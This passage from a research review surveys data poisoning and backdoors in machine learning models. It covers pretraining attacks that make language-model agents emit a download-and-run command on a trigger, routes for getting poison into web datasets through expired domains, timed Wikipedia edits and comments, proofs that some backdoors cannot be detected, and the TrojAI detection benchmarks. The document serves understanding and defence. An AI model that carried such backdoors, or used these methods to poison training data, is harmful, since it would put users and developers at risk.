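If every prompt has the same single-attempt success rate $p$, a Pass@32 of 92.7% means $1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927$, so $p=1-0.073^{1/32}$, or about 7.9%. If some prompts work more often than others, the average rate must be higher, because extra successes on a prompt that has already worked don't raise Pass@32. A Pass@32 of 92.7% is therefore compatible with any average single-attempt rate from about 7.9% to 92.7%.

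The measured Pass@1 was 50.9%, so about half of all single attempts produced the command. For the rare trigger, it was 1.8%. If every prompt had had a 1.8% chance of success, Pass@32 would have been about 44%, but it was 10.5%. Most of the successes must have come from a small share of the prompts, or from the most strongly poisoned of the three models. An attacker who could choose where to put the rare trigger would succeed more often than the 1.8% average.

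The researchers counted a success when the command appeared in the agent's answer, but they did not run it. Another AI model judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare one would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

### Larger models and smaller doses

When Hu and colleagues used declarations, attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All the models in the table were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the training data can't explain the trend. For the ordinary trigger, even the least successful 4B run did better than the most successful 1.7B run. The evidence for the rare trigger is weaker because the ranges of results for different model sizes overlap.

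The researchers also tested lower poisoning rates, training only one model per setting. For the 4B model with the rare trigger, lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced Pass@32 from 20.0% in the comparison run to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. Less poison is very unlikely to have made the backdoor stronger, so the small rise is probably noise. In that last test, the agent produced the command for 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and for none of the same prompts without it. That model therefore did have a backdoor, but another run might give a different number.

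Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training text predicts all of these results. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. The smaller models had smaller training sets, so the poison was a larger share of their text, but the success rate did not consistently rise or fall with that share or with model size. The 1.7B model had a higher attack success rate than all three main runs at that size, although it had read only about a tenth as much poison. Because single runs differ this much, the low-dose tests are weak evidence of any trend.

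With 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, none of the three sizes ever produced the command after post-training.

### Similar amounts of poison, different outcomes

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, or $250\times1{,}680=420{,}000$ tokens. The smallest amount of poisoned text that worked on Hu and colleagues' 4B model was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack worked at every model size, while Hu and colleagues' barely worked, even though it used almost the same amount of poisoned text and spread it over ten times as many documents.

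| | Gibberish | Download and run a script |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | about 500,000 |
| Model size | 600M to 13B | 4B |
| Clean post-training before the test | None | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Measure of success | Average perplexity rises by more than 50 | The exact command and address appear |
| Result | Success at every size | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, 0.07% of single attempts |

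The payload is one reason for the difference. Almost any random string counts as gibberish, but a command has to be right in every detail, including the web address. Suppose, for illustration, that a command is 20 tokens long and the model has a 90% chance of getting each token right. It would then produce the whole command correctly only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the time. At 99% per token, it would do so 82% of the time.

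The two experiments also differed in post-training. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish before the model had been trained as an assistant, when it only continued text. Hu and colleagues' agent had gone through three more stages of training and had to produce the command in a conversation format that was not in the poison. Post-training is probably not the whole explanation, however, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and DPO after only a million tokens of poison.

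The measures of success are also too different to put the results on one scale. A large average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many prompts produced gibberish, and a Pass@32 of 1.4% is 20 times the single-attempt rate from the same test. Separating these causes would require planting both payloads with the same number of documents, putting both models through the same post-training and reporting single-attempt success for each.

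### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Results appear to conflict on whether safety training removes backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* found that it did not do so reliably, but the backdoors in that study were planted by fine-tuning. The table below compares tests from the pretraining studies and one test in which Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning.

| Study | Payload | Clean training after the poison | Result |
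|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and DPO | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers | Fine-tuning and DPO, with safety data | No consistent effect left |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (Pythia) | More pretraining on clean text | Slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (Pythia) | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Close to 0% |
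| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers (Llama, poisoned during fine-tuning) | About 100,000 harmless examples | Close to 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Download and run a script (4B, ordinary trigger) | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Survived, at 50.9% per attempt |

Much of the conflict can be explained by whether the clean training opposes the payload. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply. The German questions likewise opposed a backdoor that makes the model switch to German, and 100 of them cut the attack success rate in a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. Souly and colleagues designed that test as a stand-in for safety training. But a developer who doesn't know the payload can't write examples against it, and normal post-training data is unlikely to include examples that teach a model not to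 download a particular script.

The amount of poison matters too. Llama's backdoor disappeared after training on about 100,000 harmless examples, even though they did not directly train against it. Hu and colleagues trained their agent on more clean examples than that, five times over, and its backdoor survived. This may be because Llama learned its backdoor from a small set of fine-tuning examples, whereas the agent was trained on 100 million tokens of poison spread throughout pretraining.

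Training on clean data can make a backdoor work more often. Just after pretraining, the 4B model with the ordinary trigger had an average Pass@32 of 30.2%, because it had not yet learned to answer in the agent's format. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. DPO and reinforcement learning then barely changed the rate. A developer who tested only the base model could have badly underestimated the risk.

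Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. Poisoned Pythia models sometimes switched to German after a phrase that resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. Poisoning early in training may therefore help an attacker, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

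### Secrets that never appear in the training text

All of these attacks put the trigger and payload in the poisoned text, where a defender could search for them. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, showed that this isn't strictly necessary. They looked for other text that would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a secret prompt and response. In symbols, they chose the poison $x^{(p)}$ to maximise

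$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^{(s)}\mid x^{(s)}),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^{(p)})\right),$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the secret prompt and $y^{(s)}$ the secret response. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same.

The method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned. Bouaziz and colleagues intended it to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained on the data. They checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's top 20 predictions, or a smaller number of top predictions, and the best result had about a $10^{-55}$ probability of arising by chance. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned from the poison, but it doesn't mean the model would normally give the secret response.

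An attacker would also have to know how the target model splits text into tokens, and knowing the model's design would help. The poisoned text is mostly a jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter caught all of it. The researchers did not test whether post-training removes the secret.

### Steps between these experiments and a commercial model

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The largest that learned to issue a command had 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success was still rising at that size. Their guess is reasonable, but commercial training may differ in more than model size. If a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (an invented but plausible figure), 2,500 poisoned documents would average 6 billion tokens apart.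 Larger batches would also reduce each document's share of an update.

None of the studies included mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training when many developers now focus on high-quality text. The results on Pythia suggest that this stage could weaken a backdoor if the text is clean. But if some poisoned documents pass as high quality, the model may train on them more often, which could strengthen the backdoor.

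Filtering may be the most important missing step. Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to the web dataset FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so the documents never had to pass those filters. A perplexity filter would easily find the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used. Declarations written in ordinary English would probably be much harder to find, although hundreds of thousands of documents that mention the same obscure web address share an obvious feature. The attacker could use fewer documents, but the backdoor was much less reliable in the low-dose tests.

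## Measurements of real training pipelines and surveys of practitioners

The researchers who pretrained models on poisoned text put the poison into the training set themselves, but an outsider would have to get it there through the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how hard that would be for datasets that people were downloading.

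### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets whose publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. Some of the domains have expired by then, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it.

The researchers looked up every domain on the lists, kept those that had expired and were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the largest dataset (2.3 billion images) and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a small dataset from 2014. Older lists are easier to poison, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on its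 release date 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still used these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict standard, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

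An attacker who controls a very small share of a dataset's images can change how a model classifies a chosen picture. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on that copy misclassified a picture of the attacker's choice 60% of the time. This attack isn't a backdoor because it has no trigger, but an attacker could insert poisoned images for a backdoor in the same way.

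Their second attack targets the Wikipedia snapshots that developers use for training. If a malicious edit is present when an article is copied, it stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Wikipedia takes snapshots twice a month and copies articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of data on how quickly editors undo changes, they estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents would need far less than 6.5% of articles.

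After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a value that changes if the file does. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring a match therefore discards about 60% of the available images, though many of these may only have been resized or compressed. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended taking articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they changed the procedure.

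Hashes reveal only changes made after the publisher compiled the list. They are little help with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many pretraining datasets, because a page could already contain poisoned text when the crawler first collects it.

### Comments on other people's websites

Anyone can add text to a web page that has an open comment section. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would end up in a training set. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced the existing comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. The chance of inclusion is a product of three terms:

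$$P(\text{include})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment extracted}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}}\approx0.13\%.$$

The first term comes from a sample of 181,857 pages. The second is the share of planted comments that survived when software converted the pages to plain text. Most of the loss came from the filters. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the poison had little effect on filtering. The filters are applied to whole pages, and one short comment makes little difference to the result.

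The 0.13% figure covers all crawled pages, including the 97% that have no comments. If an attacker posts only on pages with a comment section, the success rate is $0.719\times0.055$, or about 4%. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would then take about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues' figure of 100,000 to a million pages includes all the pages where the attacker couldn't post.

The real number of attempts is probably well above 6,300. In another count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. Many sites also have spam filters or moderators, which the simulation left out, and the crawler has to visit the page again after the comment appears. (The two counts are also hard to reconcile. In the first sample, 3.4% of the pages is only about 6,200, although that sample drew on twice as many crawl files.)

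Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, random characters like those used in gibberish attacks survived in 1.2% of documents. A trigger string attached to a harmful question survived in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove most crude backdoors. It might do less against the declarations that Hu and colleagues used, because they are written in ordinary prose, although that attack also needs the exact command and web address to survive.

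Advertisements did not prove a workable way to get poisoned text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text adverts, because scripts load the adverts after the crawler has saved the page.

The researchers pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with added claims that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred that company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to less than three percentage points. The claims had no trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor planted through comments would survive fine-tuning.

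### The case against laboratory attacks

Critics had argued well before this that published attacks succeed partly because researchers choose convenient conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran attacks on image classifiers under nearly their original settings, changed one setting at a time, and then tested all the attacks under the same rules. The table shows the success rates of two backdoor attacks whose poisoned images are meant to look normal and keep their correct labels.

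| Conditions | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 86% | 69% |
| Victim uses a standard network | 80% | 18% |
| Victim uses standard training, with randomly flipped and cropped images | 1% | 11% |
| Common benchmark, model trained from scratch | 1% | 2.7% |

Developers would normally use the training methods in the middle two rows to improve accuracy, not to defend against attacks, so the original figures are weak evidence of what would happen to a typical victim.

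The benchmark result is less clear-cut, because its rules also required poisoned images to look natural. Halving the permitted change to each pixel was enough to lower the clean-label attack's success rate to 10%. The rule makes sense for datasets that people inspect, but Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers don't need such stealth when nobody looks at the images, as is usual with data collected from the web. The benchmark may therefore understate the risk for large web datasets. Some newer attacks also did better on the benchmark. Witches' Brew, which makes a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger, succeeded 26–32% of the time against models trained from scratch.

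Schwarzschild and colleagues also objected to measuring the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. When they increased the training set from 500 to 50,000 images and kept the poisoning rate at 1%, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, while the convex polytope attack's fell from 100% to 26%. Studies that report the same poisoning rate may therefore not be comparable if their training sets differ in size.

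They also doubted that attackers could control enough of the training data. In the first 100 Google Images results for each of ten categories, such as "frog" and "dog", the most common source supplied 5 to 14 pictures. An attacker who controlled a tenth of one category in a dataset with 1,000 categories would have only 0.01% of the data, far less than most poisoning papers assumed at the time.

### Poisoning a model trained on people's phones

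The same dispute arose over federated learning, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word. In each round, a server sends the current model $\theta_t$ to $n$ devices. Device $k$ trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the change $\Delta_k$, and the server adds the average change to the model:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k,$$

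where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Anyone who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes.

Some of the leading attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices. For an app with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones, as *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out. The paper argues for a limit of 0.1% if the attacker only changes the data on each phone, and 0.01% if the attacker breaks into the phone and writes the update directly. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's assumed price of $25 each. An attacker with access to that many phones could also make money in easier ways, such as stealing passwords.

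These limits are informed judgements based on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew a real system but also had an interest in its reputation.

The table shows the accuracy of the shared model when the server simply averages the updates, with no defence.

| Task | No attack | Altered data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
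|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With plain averaging, an attacker who controls one device in 10,000 can reduce the model's accuracy by ten percentage points, so Shejwalkar and colleagues' description of it as highly robust seems too strong. Their case is stronger when the server has a basic defence, such as limiting the size of each update by replacing $\Delta_k$ with $\tau\Delta_k/\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$ whenever its length exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With robust ways of combining updates, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1% of the devices.

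But the study is mainly about untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse at everything. The researchers chose these because they affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. A backdoor leaves normal accuracy intact, and updates from honest devices do little to counteract it, just as clean text does little during pretraining. The table therefore doesn't measure how well federated learning resists backdoors.

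### What later results changed

Carlini and colleagues answered part of the criticism about access by showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the training data, a share Schwarzschild and colleagues thought small, for as little as $60. One attack needed only a fortieth of that share.

At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. This result also weakens the argument that outsiders control too small a share of the training data to plant a backdoor. Collecting more of the web may even help attackers, since it gives them more places to post poisoned text.

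Hu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who could only publish text, which is much less power than critics had complained about. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Jagielski, had worked on the study of expired domains. Combining the poison counts from these two pretraining studies with the 4% survival rate for comments roughly indicates how much an attacker would have to post.

| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Comments needed at 4% survival |
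|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, all model sizes tested | 250 | 6,300 |
| Run a command, rare trigger (4B model, 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts) | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| Run a command, ordinary trigger (4B model, 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts) | 500,000 | 13 million |

These numbers are optimistic for the attacker because they count a short comment as a whole poisoned document. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' documents about 200, whereas a 37.5-word comment is roughly 50 tokens. A comment with hundreds of random tokens would also be more likely to fail the filters or attract a moderator. One person with a bot could plausibly post a few thousand comments, but posting thirteen million would be a major spam campaign. An attacker could also use other routes, such as expired domains or new websites, but Graf and colleagues' survival rate doesn't apply to those.

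The critics are therefore still right that many experiments give the attacker an unrealistic degree of control over the training data. Wenger and colleagues, for example, poisoned a quarter of the training data in their tests with sunglasses and bandanas, and few outsiders could do that to a real face-recognition system. The criticism is weaker for pretraining on web text, where the attacker needs no special access and may have to poison only a small number of documents.

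### What practitioners report

Surveys are another way to judge whether these threat models match reality. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. The organisations worried about poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. The sample included no startups, and 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity, so the survey probably overstates how worried the average company was.

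Ten of the organisations interviewed relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two built their systems without an existing toolkit or platform. Nearly all of them therefore depended on somebody else's software, but not necessarily on somebody else's weights, since a company can use a toolkit such as PyTorch to train a model entirely on its own data.

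Practitioners' concern about attacks is weak evidence of how often they happen. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about attacks as well as concerns, and some reported that they had encountered poisoning or evasion (the use of adversarial examples) in practice. Such reports could overstate how common attacks are, because people may mistake bad data for an attack, or understate it, because victims are unlikely to notice a backdoor that works as intended.

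In a later paper, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues compared the attackers that academics imagine with the way companies use AI. Earlier surveys had found low to medium concern about AI security among practitioners, which could mean that practitioners underestimate the danger. Grosse and colleagues suggest instead that the danger may be small, because companies give outsiders little access to their models. This is a good argument about attacks that require many queries to a model or a copy of its weights, but it is weaker for poisoning, because an attacker can post text on the web or publish a dataset without any access to the victim's model.

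*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is a user study of the gap between research and practice. The 2020 and 2022 figures are now old. Companies have since begun to fine-tune downloaded language models and connect them to tools, so a survey today would need to cover where the weights came from, who supplied the fine-tuning data, and whether anyone checked either for poisoning.

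### Data filtering at frontier developers

The public knows most about developers who publish their data, such as the makers of Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb. They have disclosed their sources and released their filtering tools, which let Graf and colleagues run their simulation. The filters remove spam, repetition and poor writing, but were not designed to recognise deliberate attacks.

The companies behind the largest commercial models don't publish comparable detail. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate comes from a single pipeline, and that these companies' crawlers may visit different pages, return at different intervals and apply different filters. If a company stripped out all comments before training, the inclusion rate for this attack would be close to zero. The rate could be several times higher at a company with looser filters than Dolma 3's, which removed about 95%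 of the pages.

Graf and colleagues recommend filtering comments separately from the rest of the page, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text. Outsiders can't tell whether frontier developers already do any of this, or how much of their web text they rewrite. A developer could run the same simulation on its own pipeline and publish the survival rate without revealing its filters.

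Keeping the filters secret may not protect a company much, although it makes it harder for an attacker to test poison in advance. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, telling it each time whether they had survived the whole pipeline. The later versions did not survive significantly more often than the first ones, probably because a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it.

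## Proofs and blind tests on finding a hidden backdoor

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't check how the developer filtered the training data. It can only examine the model, and a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a backdoor that was there. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and its scanner never raises a false alarm. If the scanner catches 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%, so the company has learned very little. (These numbers are invented.)

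### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every test that runs in a reasonable time. Their simpler construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is theirs. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Cryptographers believe that nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key.

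The attacker starts with an ordinary classifier $h$ and adds a signature check. One part of each input, $u(x)$, serves as the message and another part, $v(x)$, as the signature. In a photograph, for example, the signature could consist of tiny differences in the brightness of some pixels. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's chosen label} & \text{if } v(x) \text{ is a valid signature of } u(x),\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

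Ordinary photographs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier works normally on them, but the attacker can sign any photograph by changing it slightly. A tester who found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagreed would have forged a signature. If forging one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would need about $10^{22}$ years. Capturing one of the attacker's photographs would not show the tester how to make another, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

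This backdoor is black-box undetectable, which means that nobody can find it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. More exactly, for every efficient test $T$ that works this way,

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $T$ outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter in practice. The construction works for any model, but somebody who could read the model's code or weights might notice the signature check.

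White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the tester also has the architecture, weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain algorithms that learn over random features. Such an algorithm passes each input through a layer of fixed random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but chooses numbers for that layer that look random and contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

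The researchers conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorems rule out a scanner that can tell, for every possible classifier, whether it is clean, but they don't show that the backdoors in earlier sections are undetectable. The white-box proof doesn't cover language models, because their developers train all the layers, and a few hundred poisoned documents are unlikely to teach a model to verify cryptographic signatures. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes backdoors planted by poisoning from cryptographic ones.

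In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues (2024) asked when defence is possible against an attacker with less freedom. In their game, the attacker must change a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees of moderate size. But it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code no longer reveals how it works.

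Large neural networks can represent obfuscated programs, but the proof gives no reason to think ordinary training would produce one. The positive results depend on limiting what the attacker can do. Here the trigger must be random, and the projection defence of Bharti and colleagues works only if the trigger lies outside the safe subspace.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020, measured how often scanners catch ordinary backdoors, which worst-case proofs don't establish. It tested the scanners on models that their developers could not see. The programme's test teams trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, cyber models, grid-world agents and finally large language models.

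In each round, NIST released some models for practice and kept the rest hidden. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no network connection, so nobody could inspect a hidden model by hand and adjust the answer. Later rounds supplied fewer practice models, in some cases only one clean model and one with a trojan.

Most of the detectors used one of two approaches. The first, weight analysis, computes statistics from the weights without running the model, such as the average, spread and eigenvalues of each layer. A classifier trained on the practice models then uses these statistics to flag suspicious models. Weight analysis is fast, but it is less accurate on larger models, because a big network has more room for many small changes that add up to a backdoor.

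Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a target label $t$ it looks for a small patch that turns many clean images $x$ into that label:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\circ x+m\circ\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

As before, $m$ marks where the patch goes and $\Delta$ is its content. The last term keeps the patch small. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The search can be very slow. In one object-detection round with a limit of ten minutes per model, existing scanners took 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Words are harder to search than pixels because they can't be changed in small steps, so the same team searched over weighted mixtures of words and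 gradually pushed each mixture towards a single word.

The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in eight rounds. The measure is AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
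| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | n/a | 1.00 |

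These scores are impressive, but AUC measures only how well a detector ranks a group of models. A buyer with one model has to decide whether the detector's score for that model is high enough to reject it. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would score 0.69. The weight-analysis detector with an AUC of 0.72 on network traffic classifiers scored 0.97, so a buyer would have done better to assume 50% for every model than to use its probabilities.

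### Results for grid-world agents and language models

The near-perfect results on LavaWorld came partly from a team led by SRI International, which detected trojans without reconstructing the trigger. The team measured how small changes to each part of an agent's observation affected its chosen action and its estimate of future reward. Nearby lava counted against walking forward in clean agents but not in agents with a trojan, even when no trigger was present. A classifier trained on agents from the first round reached an AUC of 0.98 in the randomized version without retuning.

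This is good evidence that a backdoor can change an agent's ordinary responses enough to reveal the backdoor. But the payload in both rounds was walking into lava, and the teams could learn to recognize its signs from more than 200 practice agents per round. Someone checking a warehouse robot would not know which harmful action to look for. TrojAI later added agents that had to remember whether they had seen the trigger, and a simulated wheeled robot whose trigger was other objects flanking or following it.

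In the April 2024 language-model round, each trigger and payload was a fixed phrase. This made the backdoors easy to find, because fine-tuning had repeated the phrases so often that the model would complete a trigger after its first word. The Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words almost every time. If the token is the payload's first, the model tends to produce the rest.

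BAIT's perfect AUC comes from only 12 hidden models. If six had trojans, a scanner that caught 70% of such models would still catch all six about 12% of the time. The team's own test on 125 language models is more convincing. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. But these models also had fixed payloads, and a backdoor that makes a model answer any harmful question has no single sentence for BAIT to find.

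This limit helps explain why Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" despite the perfect scores. They point out that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and that nobody can search all possible text. For the next round, in October 2024, the test team chose a payload with variable wording. The model answered the question correctly and then advertised a related, made-up product.

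Some detectors also struggled with weakly learned backdoors. A backdoored model could enter the April 2024 round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute collected 12 models that had missed this threshold and tested them with the four detectors that had earned perfect scores. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change had lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is worrying because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. The rare trigger that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining worked in only 1.8% of single attempts, which would have excluded it from TrojAI's main test.

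### Overfitting and transfer between tasks

A detector can overfit, memorising its practice models instead of learning what backdoors have in common. In the February 2021 image round, one team's early entries did very well on the practice models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the practice models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the team had reduced the overfitting. NIST also kept another set of models to check whether teams were learning about the test set by submitting repeatedly, and found no sign of this in the teams it examined.

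Detectors often failed on models from other rounds even when the task was the same. NIST tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Some detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one group's entries transferred better with each round. Transfer between tasks was harder still. SRI's analysis of weight gradients had an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors but only 0.51 on the February 2023 object detectors. The teams had to do substantial work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

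Reese and colleagues report that the detectors were most sensitive to factors including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. An attacker chooses most of these and doesn't tell the victim. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the improvement did not always appear on the models NIST had held back.

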